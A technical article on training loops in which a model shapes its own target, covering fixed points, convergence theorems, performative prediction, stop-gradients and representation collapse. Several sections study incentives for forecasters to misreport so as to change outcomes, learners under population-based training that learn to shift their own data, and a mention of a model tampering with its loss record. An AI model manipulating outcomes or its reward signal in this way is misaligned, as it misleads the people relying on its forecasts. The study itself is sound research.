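# Training targets that depend on the model being trained, and the fixed points they reach

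## When a model helps to set its own training target

Some machine-learning models help produce the training data for their next version. For example, a video site may use a model to predict how many minutes a visitor would spend on each video, then put the videos with the highest predictions at the top of the page. People tend to watch what they can easily find, so a high prediction itself increases the recorded watch time. When engineers train the next model on those records, they fit it partly to the quality of the videos and partly to the old model's effect. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses this example and describes retraining as a closed loop between model and data.

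In ordinary supervised learning, the target doesn't depend on the model. Engineers who train a program to read handwritten digits start with scanned digits labeled with the right answers, and those labels stay the same whatever the program outputs. Progress means matching them more closely. On the video site, however, the target changes whenever the engineers deploy a new model. A *training loop* is any procedure in which the current model influences the target for the next version.

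The usual check, testing on held-out records, doesn't reliably expose the loop, because the loop produced those records too. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) makes this point about live recommenders, where a test on such records favours systems that resemble the one that shaped the records.

Comparing outcomes at a single moment can also mislead. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated shoppers and music listeners, starting from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening histories. At each choice, a simulated user picked from the recommended list with a set probability and otherwise followed a formula for personal taste. The researchers retrained the recommender at regular intervals on the choices so far. When they compared only the end states, heavier use of recommendations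 could seem to broaden what individuals consumed. When they held the rate of use constant and followed the rounds in order, individual diversity fell under every recommender they tried. Because the tastes are formulas, the size of the effect on a real site remains open.

### Four ways in

A model can enter its own target through the data, the labels, the grade, or the opponent or helper.

On the video site, the model influences its target through the *data*. The recorded watch times are accurate, but the model changed the viewing behaviour they measure.

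With *labels*, the model supplies the supposedly correct answer but doesn't change the world. In image segmentation, for example, a first model outlines the objects in unlabelled pictures, and engineers train the next model on those outlines as if a person had drawn them. *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion* (2026) warns that ragged boundaries, merged objects and missing parts can get worse when predictions become training targets. Its method checks the proposed outlines against movement in the video. That movement is an *outside signal*, a part of the target that the model does not influence.

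The *grade* is the score that training tries to raise. A self-rewarding language model grades its own answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a bare version in which an answer's grade is the likelihood the current model assigns to it, so the loop is self-contained. Many practical versions keep more human input. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, lists human-written prompts, human-defined judging formats and a supervised start among what they often keep.

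Finally, the model can be its own *opponent or helper*. A chess program that practises against a copy of itself (self-play) faces a stronger opponent as it improves. In iterated amplification, a person uses the current model to help work out the answers that the next model will learn to give.

### One round as a function

In all of these loops, the current model produces its own training target, and training on that target produces a new model. The *update map* is the function from the old model to the new one. If x is the model and T is the map, one round replaces x with T(x), the next gives T(T(x)), and so on. Real models have billions of parameters, but a model with a single parameter is enough to show most of what can happen.

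Suppose a model answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly with probability x. Nobody has the right answers, so the engineers sample three independent answers to each question and take the majority as the label. The label is right if all three samples are right, which has probability x³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3x²(1 − x). If the next model reproduces the labels perfectly, its accuracy is the sum:

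T(x) = 3x² − 2x³

A pocket calculator gives the following accuracies from three starting points.

| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.284 | 0.197 | 0.101 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.716 | 0.803 | 0.899 | 0.972 |

A *fixed point* is a model that the update map returns unchanged. This map has three, at 0, 0.5 and 1. The fixed point at 0.5 is *repelling*. If the model is moved from 0.5 to 0.49, the next round gives about 0.485, so the gap has grown from 0.01 to 0.015, and it keeps growing. The other two are *attracting*, which means the loop returns to them after a small disturbance. The *basin* of a fixed point is the set of starting models from which the loop ends there. Every start below 0.5 is in the basin of 0, and every start above 0.5 is in the basin of 1.

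In one dimension, the slope of the update map at a fixed point usually determines whether the point attracts or repels. This slope is the *feedback strength*, the amount by which the target moves per unit of change in the model. The point attracts if the slope's absolute value is below 1 and repels if it is above 1. For the majority-vote map, the slope is 6x − 6x², which is 1.5 at the midpoint and 0 at both ends.

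Researchers have met the same hazard in real training, though the toy example leaves out a great deal. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports on language models that learned from majority votes over their own answers to mathematics problems. Training increasingly rewarded agreement, even on wrong answers, and tended towards collapse. When the researchers instead used a fixed set of votes from the starting model, training was much steadier and performance was comparable. In the toy example, storing the first set of labels would stop the loop after one round. This would limit both the damage and the gain, since a start of 0.4 would end at 0.352 instead of 0, and a start of 0.6 would end at 0.648 instead of 1.

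A loop need not end at a fixed point. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation system that recommends the fastest route until so many drivers take it that it is no longer the fastest. Suppose that drivers avoid whichever road looks busier. If x is the predicted share of cars on the main road, let the actual share be 1 − (3x² − 2x³). The engineers fit each new prediction to the last actual share. Starting from 0.4, the predictions are 0.648, 0.284, 0.803, 0.101 and 0.972, and the swings widen until the loop alternates between values near 0 and near 1. Such a repeating sequence is called a *cycle*. Like a fixed point, a cycle can attract or repel, and it has a basin.

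Writing the loop as T(x) assumes that the current model alone determines the next target. But people's tastes may depend on everything a site has shown them. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) therefore tracked the user's interest as a changing quantity alongside the recommender's model. When history matters in this way, the input to T has to include the state of the users as well as the model. Otherwise, the same model will appear to produce different targets on different days.

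### What two theorems guarantee

Iterating by hand works for one number. For anything larger, two classical theorems do much of the work.

Banach's 1922 theorem applies to *contractions*, which are maps that multiply the distance between any two inputs by at most a constant below 1. If a contraction takes a space into itself, and the space has no missing limit points, then the map has exactly one fixed point and iteration converges to it from any start. Suppose a video on the video site earns 4 minutes of watch time on its merits, plus half a minute for each minute predicted. Retraining then turns a prediction w into 4 + 0.5w. Starting from 0, the next predictions are 4, 6, 7, 7.5; starting from 20, they are 14, 11, 9.5, 8.75. Both sequences approach 8, and the distance to 8 halves every round.

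The constant factor matters because a map can bring any two different inputs closer together and still have no fixed point. One example is x + 1/x on the numbers from 1 upwards. Starting from 1, it gives 2, 2.5, 2.9 and keeps growing. The proportional shrinkage approaches zero as the inputs grow, so no single factor below 1 works for every pair.

When the condition fails, Banach's theorem does not apply, and the map may or may not settle. The majority-vote map is not a contraction, because it stretches distances around 0.5, but it still settles from every starting point. Other maps that fail the condition diverge. If the video site's feedback strength rises from 0.5 to 1.5, predictions that start at 0 become 4, 10, 19 and then 32.5 minutes. The only fixed point is now −8 minutes, which no video can have. One of the models of user interest that Jiang and colleagues examined has this linear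 form, in which the next level of interest is (1 + k) times the present one plus a constant b. Interest grows without limit when the size of 1 + k exceeds 1, unless it starts exactly on the fixed point.

Brouwer's theorem, from 1911, has much weaker conditions. It states that any continuous map that takes a compact convex set into itself has at least one fixed point. In ordinary space, compact means the set is bounded and includes its edges, and convex means the straight line between any two of its points stays inside. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the one-dimensional case with a pencil drawing. If you draw a square with its diagonal and connect the left side to the right side with an unbroken line that stays within the square, the line must touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the output equals the input.

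Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but not that it is unique or that repeated retraining converges to it. The navigation map is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, so it must have a fixed point, which is at 0.5. The slope there is −1.5, and because its magnitude is greater than 1, retraining from any other prediction moves away from 0.5, the only forecast that would have come true.

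*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a model changes the data it learns from, a fixed point can be hard to find by any method, not only by naive retraining. Once the feedback slightly exceeds the level at which retraining is certain to be a contraction, finding even an approximate fixed point is in general as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. The researchers consider an efficient algorithm for that unlikely. How slight the excess can be depends on the precision required.

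Continuity is also easy to lose. Suppose every driver takes the main road when its predicted share of drivers is below one half, and every driver avoids it otherwise. The actual share is then 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 if it is not, so no forecast can be correct. A hard threshold anywhere between the model's output and people's response can create a jump like this. Perdomo and colleagues exclude such jumps by assumption in *Performative Prediction* (2020), which studies models whose deployment changes the data. They show that retraining has a fixed point if the data shift by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the model, the set of possible models is compact, and the loss is convex in the model and jointly continuous in the data and the model.

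### Three separate questions

Anyone judging a training loop needs to know whether it settles, whether it returns after a disturbance, and whether the point where it settles is good. A loop can meet one of these conditions and fail another. A majority-vote loop that starts at exactly 0.5 has settled, but the slightest error in one round of training will move it away from that point. At 0, the same loop has settled and will return after a disturbance, but the model gets every question wrong.

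In that last example, a different start could have led to a better basin. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a case in which the bad outcome does not depend on the start. In one numerical version, the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, and deploying it makes every data point equal to z = 0.75θ. The loss, where lower is better, is −θz + θ²/2. For positive values, one can read θ as the shelf space a shop gives to a product, z as the demand it creates, and the loss as profit with the sign reversed.

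With z held constant, the loss is lowest at θ = z, so each round replaces θ with 0.75θ. This is a contraction, so by Banach's theorem the loop has one fixed point, 0, and converges to it from any starting point and after any disturbance. Substituting z = 0.75θ into the loss gives each model's loss on the data it produces itself, which is −0.25θ².

| Model θ | Data it produces | Loss on those data |
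| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.5625 | −0.141 |
| 0.5625 | 0.422 | −0.079 |
| 0 (the limit) | 0 | 0 |

The fixed point is the worst model in the range, and each round of retraining moves closer to it, even though each step is a correct response to the current data. At θ = 1, the shop sees a demand of 0.75. If demand stayed there, cutting the shelf space to 0.75 would lower the loss from −0.25 to −0.281. But demand falls along with the shelf space, so the loss rises to −0.141.

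At θ = 0 there is no demand, so the shop's best response is to give the product no shelf space, and refitting the model gives θ = 0 again. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers, because the data collected there never contradict the model. The shop could discover its mistake only by putting the product back on the shelf.

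## Choosing what the update treats as fixed

In the shelf-space example, each round of retraining treated current demand as fixed. An update that also accounted for how shelf space changes demand would have moved away from 0 instead of towards it. The two updates have the same loss function and customers, but differ in whether they account for the model's influence on its own target. Anyone who builds a training loop makes this choice, sometimes without noticing.

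### Stable models and optimal models

Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying the model θ, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss on a data point z. The function D is the *distribution map*. *Performative Prediction* defines two kinds of solution. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest average loss when each candidate faces the data that it would itself produce:

θ_opt = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ)

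A *performatively stable* model has the lowest average loss on the data that it already produces:

θ_st = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ_st)

E is the average, and "arg min" is the θ that makes it smallest. Changing θ changes both the loss and the data in the formula for θ_opt, but only the loss in the formula for θ_st, where the data stay fixed. Each round of retraining solves the second, easier problem with the current model's data in place of D(θ_st), so the fixed points of repeated retraining are the stable models.

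Training by gradient steps offers the same choice. A small change to the model affects its average loss both by changing how well the model fits the existing data and by shifting the data. A *stop-gradient* is an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when computing the gradient, without changing its value. Applying one to the data distribution removes the effect of the shift from the update. Training can then converge only to a model whose fit to the current data no small change would improve. If the loss is convex, that model is stable. Without the stop-gradient, training moves toward an optimal model, or at least a local optimum.

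A problem can have an optimal model but no stable one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) includes a problem with its optimum at 1/2 and no stable point. The example of the drivers who all switch roads when the forecast reaches one half also has an optimum but no stable point. A forecast of exactly one half has a squared error of 0.25, and every other forecast has a larger error.

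Whether a designer should want the stable point or the optimum depends on whether moving the target is a legitimate way to succeed. The shop wants profit however it comes about, so it wants the optimum, and the stable point at θ = 0 is a failure. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) also prefer the optimum for agents that learn from reward in an environment that reacts to them. They note a provable gap between the stable policy and the optimal one, and their algorithm reaches the optimal policy by including the environment's reaction when it estimates the gradient. For a forecaster, the stable point is usually preferable.

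### A forecast that changes its own odds

A *scoring rule* assigns a score to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Let S(p, q) be the average score for reporting p when the true probability is q. The rule is *proper* if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, so an honest report scores at least as high as any other. It is *strictly proper* if every dishonest report scores lower.

Squared error, with the sign reversed so that higher is better, is strictly proper. For a yes-or-no event, the expected squared error is

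q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term measures how unpredictable the event is, and the second measures how far the report is from the true probability q. If the forecaster can't affect q, they can change only the second term, so the best report is p = q. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, and with its sign reversed it is the usual loss for training language models. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecaster has no influence on the event, and that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

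Suppose a website publishes a forecast p that a concert will sell out, and a high forecast brings in buyers. Let the true probability of a sell-out be f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. If engineers refit the forecast to the outcomes after each round, a forecast that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.65, then 0.525, then 0.4625, and converges to 0.4. There the forecast matches the true probability, since f(0.4) = 0.4.

A forecaster that optimises through its effect on the outcome reaches a different forecast from one that treats q as fixed. Substituting q = 0.2 + 0.5p into the expected squared error cancels the p² terms and leaves 0.2 + 0.1p, which is lowest at p = 0. The forecaster therefore reports that a sell-out is impossible, although the probability of a sell-out is then 0.2.

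| Report p | True probability f(p) | Slope of the loss with f(p) held fixed | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 0.65 | 0.525 | 0.25 | 0.265 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.20 |

With a stop-gradient on f(p), the slope is 2(p − f(p)), which equals p − 0.4, so each update moves the report towards 0.4. With a step size of 0.5, the updates reproduce the retraining sequence exactly. The full slope, which includes the report's effect on the event, is 0.1 everywhere. With the same step size, each update then lowers the report by 0.05, taking it from 0.9 to 0 in eighteen steps.

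The false report has a lower loss because it makes the event more predictable. At a report of 0.4, the whole loss of 0.24 comes from unpredictability. At a report of 0, unpredictability falls to 0.16 and inaccuracy adds only 0.04, for a total of 0.20. Even a slightly false report lowers the loss, since moving from 0.4 to 0.39 adds 0.000025 for inaccuracy and reduces unpredictability by about 0.001.

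The optimum can also lie inside the range. In one example from *Performative Prediction*, the model forecasts 1/2 + θ for one group of people and 1/2 − θ for another, and the true probability for the first group is 1/2 + μ + εθ. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both at 0.2, the stable θ is 0.25 and the optimal θ is 0.33. The optimal model overestimates the first group's probability, giving 0.83 when the truth is 0.77, because events with extreme probabilities are easier to predict.

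This is close to a general rule. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that if a smooth influence function f is drawn at random from a sufficiently spread-out distribution, then with probability one no report strictly between the extremes is both optimal and honest. Moving slightly away from an honest report barely changes the penalty for inaccuracy, so only a coincidence could cancel the gain from shifting the event's probability. They also simulated 948 random linear influence functions with five possible outcomes. On average, the optimal report was a distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities it brought about and 0.15 from the honest fixed point. These were simple models, so the figures give only a rough idea of the problem's size.

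For yes-or-no events, a better scoring rule could in principle fix this. If the designer knows an upper limit on the forecaster's influence, some proper rule brings the optimal report as close to honesty as desired. But Oesterheld and colleagues show that such a rule must penalize the same small misreport far more in one part of the range than in another, and the ratio between the penalties grows exponentially as the allowed deviation from honesty shrinks. A model trained on such a score might forecast well near 2/3 and badly near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule brings the optimal report arbitrarily close to honesty for every influence function of a given strength. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and proposed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model where the user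 can audit the forecaster.

### Why honest forecasts are the stable ones

Changing what the update treats as fixed is easier than changing the score. In *Stop-gradients Lead to Fixed Point Predictions* (2023), Treutlein and Hudson gave a short proof that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, a prediction is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point of f.

Suppose first that p* is a fixed point, so f(p*) = p*. For any other report p,

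S(p*, f(p*)) = S(p*, p*) ≥ S(p, p*) = S(p, f(p*))

The inequality holds because the rule is proper. So no report scores better than p* while the probability stays at f(p*), which makes p* stable. Conversely, suppose p* is stable, meaning that it is a best report when the true probability is f(p*). A strictly proper rule has only one best report, the true probability, so p* = f(p*).

They also describe the situation as a game between two players, the *oracle game*. One player chooses the report p and receives S(p, q). The other chooses a belief q about the event and receives −½(f(p) − q)², so their best choice is q = f(p). In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. This requires p = q and q = f(p), so the equilibria are the fixed points of f.

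In the concert example, the only equilibrium is (0.4, 0.4). If the players start at a report of 0 and a belief of 0.2, the reporting player switches to 0.2, the other then moves to 0.3, and so on, approaching 0.4. These alternating moves are equivalent to repeated retraining. The result depends on each player taking the other's choice as given. If the reporting player instead moves first and knows that the other will respond with f(p), it chooses the p that maximises S(p, f(p)), which is again 0.

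The two players could be parts of one system, one making reports and the other keeping track of the world. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that training on historical records might produce such a system. A model's outputs can't change old records, so training never rewards it for trying to. But the training data don't determine whether the model will keep ignoring its influence once people act on its forecasts. Even if it does, that only makes it honest, and if f has several fixed points, some may be much worse than others for the people affected.

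### Partial agency

In *Partial Agency*, Demski (2019) gives that name to systems that optimise through one channel of influence and ignore another, as an optimiser does when it stops at 0.4 even though 0 has a lower loss. A forecaster that adjusts its beliefs to match the world, without trying to change the world to match its beliefs, is one example. Another is a player in a Nash equilibrium, who picks the best strategy against the others' play and ignores that they know this strategy and have responded to it.

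It is unclear why training would ever produce such a system, since one that used every channel could score higher. For supervised learning, Demski's explanation is based on how training assigns credit. A slightly wrong answer to one question might make a later question much easier. Training weakens the parts of the network that gave the wrong answer. On the later question, it strengthens whatever parts give the easy answer, including parts that did nothing to make it easy, which Demski compares to parasites. The parts that made the later question easier take the whole penalty but get only a share of the benefit, so they should lose influence over time. Reinforcement learning usually lacks this protection because it credits earlier actions with later rewards.

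Demski offers this as a rough intuition and asks whether anyone can make it formal. The argument weakens if the same parts of the network both manipulate the data and exploit the result. It also covers only influence on later questions. One commenter objected that a capable model might instead tamper with the computer's record of its current loss. Another thought this unlikely, because such a goal requires a detailed picture of the machine running the model. Demski accepted that ignoring the future is a weaker property than fitting beliefs to the world in one direction only.

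### How the choice comes undone

In the concert example, engineers can get a stop-gradient without writing one. They record the outcome y, which is 0 or 1, and take the gradient of (y − p)². The software has no formula linking y to p, so it treats y as a plain number. Averaged over many outcomes, the slope is 2(p − f(p)), the one that leads to 0.4. Oesterheld and colleagues list several ordinary changes that would lead to 0 instead.

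One is a policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning. The model samples different reports, and training makes those with higher scores more likely. Each score includes the effect of the report on the event. Reports of 0 lose 0.20 on average and reports of 0.4 lose 0.24, so the method favours 0.

Another is to learn a value for each possible report by trying reports at random and averaging each one's scores. The averages approach the values in the last column of the table above, where the best entry is again 0.

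A search over learning algorithms can also optimise through their effect, even when none of the algorithms does so itself. Suppose engineers run several algorithms and keep the one with the best total score. An algorithm that settles at the honest 0.4 loses 0.24 per round. A faulty one that stays stuck at 0.1 loses 0.21, so the engineers keep the faulty one.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents small tests for this. In each test, a learner can improve its later score by changing its own data, and it passes if it doesn't learn to do so. In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers, both with mean 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. However, predicting above 0.5 for one number makes the next round easier by removing all the variance from the other, while adding at least 0.25 to the expected squared error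 in the current round.

In the other test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by half a point and lowers the next round's by a full point. The researchers set the learner to maximize only the current reward, so it should defect, and a learner that mostly cooperates has failed.

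Plain learners passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The task and the measure of performance stayed the same, but learners in large populations often failed, and more frequent copying made failure more likely.

Looking further ahead is only part of the explanation, because failures occurred even when copying took place after every step. The researchers suspected that correlation also played a role, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, and so cooperation tends to appear alongside good rewards. To check, they ran Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, with no outer search and no weight on the future. The learner ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, but only when they arranged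 the starting conditions to produce this result. Otherwise, it always came to defect.

They also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Recommending an article raised a reader's interest in similar ones, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Over 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. This extra change appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Below that level, population-based training was associated with less change than ordinary training. Since the simulated readers shift by design, the experiment can't show how large the effect would be on a real site. But a company that compares recommenders in live use and keeps the one with the best results is running a similar outer search,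 even if each recommender learns only from recorded clicks.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that when one learner made the future easier, another benefited. This reduced failures in the two small tests to nearly the level of plain learners, although with ten learners and copying at every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. On the simulated news site, it did not significantly change the shift. The researchers think the method doesn't suit that setting because the copies of the site drift apart and end up needing different recommendations.

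### When a network predicts its own output

The same choice arises even when no people react to the model. In one common way of learning from unlabelled images, an *encoder* network turns each image into a list of numbers. It encodes two crops of the same picture, and a second network, the *predictor*, is trained to predict one crop's encoding from the other's. The encoder therefore helps to produce its own target. If it gives every image the same output, the predictor can reach zero loss, but the encodings are useless. This failure is called *collapse*. The constant output is a fixed point because training the encoder to match a constant it already produces leaves its output unchanged.

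*A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows collapse in a network that learns encodings for images of handwritten digits and for their ten labels together. In ordinary training, accuracy rose and then fell while the loss kept improving, because the label encodings moved closer together. With a stop-gradient on the target, accuracy stayed high and the label encodings stayed apart, though the loss did not fall as low. These were single runs of 200 passes through the data, and the researchers caution that rare collapses remain possible.

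A version with one number in each network shows the mechanism. Let x and y be two related measurements, let the encoder multiply its input by a, and let the predictor multiply by b. The loss is

½(bax − ay)² = ½a²(bx − y)²

Unless bx predicts y perfectly, shrinking a lowers the average loss. Training through the target therefore drives a to 0, much as the forecaster improved its score by making the event easier to predict.

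With a stop-gradient on the target ay, shrinking a no longer brings the target closer. Let ρ be the average of x², τ the average of xy, and λ the strength of weight decay, a standard pull of all parameters towards zero. In very small steps, a then changes at the rate

a × [b(τ − ρb) − λ]

With ρ = 3, τ = 2 and λ = 0.1, a and b stay equal if they start equal. If both start at 0.05, the bracket is initially −0.0075, so they shrink to 0. If both start at 0.1, it is initially 0.07, so they grow and settle near 0.61. The stop-gradient has created a useful attracting fixed point, but 0 still attracts, and the boundary between the two basins is at about 0.054.

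Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) prove much more general results in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, published at ICLR 2026. They cover both the stop-gradient and a common variant in which the target comes from a slowly moving average of past encoders. In general, neither procedure minimises the original loss. With squared error and under mild conditions, neither follows the gradient of any smooth function, so no hidden objective has a minimum that would identify the end point. If the procedures converge, they generally do not reach a collapsed solution.

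For linear networks, Ponce and colleagues prove that plain minimisation always collapses. They also prove that the rest points of the stop-gradient and moving-average procedures, if there are any, are in general attracting. One-number inputs are an exception, with a repelling set like the boundary at 0.054. The theorems do not guarantee that a run will reach a useful rest point, and it can still end at zero. In 10,000 simulated runs with one-number inputs and random settings, the stop-gradient reached a useful solution 82.0% of the time and the moving average 92.8%. All the other runs went to zero.

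*Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) works out when the collapsed solution attracts despite a stop-gradient. The result depends on the ratio of a driving force, which makes small encodings grow, to a decay, which shrinks them. Collapse attracts if this ratio is below 1 and repels if it is above 1 in at least one direction. In the one-number example without weight decay, the ratio is τ/(ρb), so any positive b below 2/3 lets a tiny encoder grow, while b = 1 sends it to zero. A predictor that starts too large can therefore cause collapse by itself. The predicted boundary appeared in more than 800 training configurations on tabular data.

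Large networks may not converge. When Ponce and colleagues trained on video for 300,000 steps, the parameters kept changing under both procedures. The accuracy of action recognition from the encodings rose at first, then levelled off with the moving average and declined with the plain stop-gradient.

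## Checking whether repeated retraining settles

When a company repeatedly refits its model to the data the previous model produced, the process can only settle at a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues' *Performative Prediction* gives the standard condition for settling, which compares how much the data change when the model changes with how steeply the loss rises around its minimum.

### The convergence theorem

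The condition uses three constants.

- γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards as the model changes. If the loss is *strongly convex* with constant γ, its slope at distance r from the best model is at least γr.
- β measures how much the data can tilt the loss. If the loss is *smooth* with constant β, moving a data point by a distance of 1 changes the slope by at most β.
- ε is the *sensitivity* of the distribution map. Changing the model by a distance of 1 shifts the data by at most ε. The shift is the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the data points would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other.

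According to the theorem, one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining is a contraction, so there is exactly one stable model and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting model.

The survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner has a short proof. Take two models, θ and φ, and let G(θ) and G(φ) be the models that one round of retraining makes of them. On the data from φ, the average loss is flat at G(φ), because that is its minimum. Now replace these data with the data from θ. They differ by at most ε|θ − φ|, so the slope at G(φ) is now at most εβ|θ − φ|. But on the new data the minimum is at G(θ), and strong convexity means that the slope at G(φ) is at least γ|G(θ) − G(φ)|. Therefore

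γ|G(θ) − G(φ)| ≤ εβ|θ − φ|

Dividing by γ gives the contraction, and Banach's theorem gives the rest.

Retraining converges faster the further the factor is below 1. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to the stable model a thousandfold. With a factor of 0.99, the same reduction can take 688 rounds. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a problem in which retraining converges no faster than the theorem guarantees, so improving the bound requires further assumptions.

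Each assumption matters. Perdomo and colleagues show what happens without strong convexity using a model θ between −1 and 1, a loss of yθ, and data in which every y equals ε times the deployed θ. If the deployed θ is positive, so is y, and refitting gives −1. If it is negative, refitting gives 1. Retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is, unless it starts at exactly 0. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that each refit lowers the loss on the current data, but deploying the new model shifts the data, which can raise the loss by an amount proportional to the square of the change in the model. Strong convexity, unlike ordinary convexity, guarantees that refitting lowers the loss by at least an amount proportional to the same square.

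Retraining can also fail to settle if the loss isn't smooth in the data. Suppose the loss is ½(θ − h(z))², where h(z) is 1 for negative z and −1 otherwise, and every data point again equals εθ. The loss is strongly convex with γ = 1, but its slope in θ jumps when z crosses zero. Retraining gives −1 if the current θ is zero or positive and 1 if it is negative, so the model alternates between the two.

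The only other way the condition can fail is if ε is at or above γ/β. A designer can raise this threshold by adding a penalty that increases γ, though the penalty also moves the stable point.

The theorem is a worst-case guarantee, so a loop that fails the condition may still settle, as the majority-vote map does from every starting point. The theorem also assumes unlimited data in each round. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues proved only that retraining gets close to the stable model, using a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) avoids this exponential growth by analysing gradient steps that each use one fresh example. If εβ/γ is below 1, the average squared distance to the stable model falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

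### The slope test

The constant ε measures the size of the data's response but not its direction, and the direction matters a great deal. Suppose that deploying θ produces data with mean 1 + sθ, and the loss is ½(z − θ)². Then γ and β are both 1, ε is the absolute value of s, and full retraining replaces θ with 1 + sθ. The fixed point is 1/(1 − s).

Instead of refitting completely, engineers can deploy the model after a single gradient step of size η, which moves θ only part of the way to its target:

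θ → θ + η(1 + sθ − θ)

The table starts both methods at 0 and uses η = 0.2.

| s | Fixed point | Full retraining | Small steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | 0.2, 0.38, 0.542, 0.688 |
| 1.2 | −5 | 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 | 0.2, 0.408, 0.624, 0.849 |
| −1.5 | 0.4 | 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.375 |

At s = 0.5, full retraining and small steps both converge to 2, but small steps take longer. At s = 1.2, both diverge, small steps more slowly. At s = −1.5, full retraining overshoots by more each time, while small steps converge to 0.4.

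The slope of the full-retraining map is s, and the slope of the small-step map is 1 − η(1 − s). Each method settles if its slope is between −1 and 1, so full retraining needs s between −1 and 1. Small steps settle for any s below 1, provided η is less than 2/(1 − s), which is 0.8 when s = −1.5. They cannot settle if s is 1 or more, because their slope is then at least 1 for every positive η.

Taking small steps is a form of *damping*. It stops overshooting, where the target moves in the opposite direction to the model, but it can't make retraining settle when the target moves in the same direction as the model and by more than the model does.

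Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that gradient steps can also fail once ε reaches γ/β, whatever the step sizes. That is consistent with the behavior above, because their result is about the worst case for a given ε, which includes responses like s = 1.2. Their own running example has a response in the opposite direction, since a low travel-time forecast for a route leads more people to take it, which makes the trip slower.

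Treutlein and Hudson proved the same pair of conditions for probability forecasts. Let f(p) be the true probability of an event after the forecast p. Full retraining converges to a fixed point if the slope of f there is between −1 and 1. Small enough gradient steps with a stop-gradient on f(p) converge if the slope is below 1 and the scoring rule is suitably smooth and curved. Both results apply only to forecasts that start near enough to the fixed point.

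Small steps therefore allow the forecast to settle in the earlier navigation example, where the slope at 0.5 is −1.5. With a step size of 0.4, the first update moves the forecast from 0.4 to 0.499, and it then settles at 0.5. In the majority-vote example, the slope at 0.5 is +1.5, and no step size makes that point attracting.

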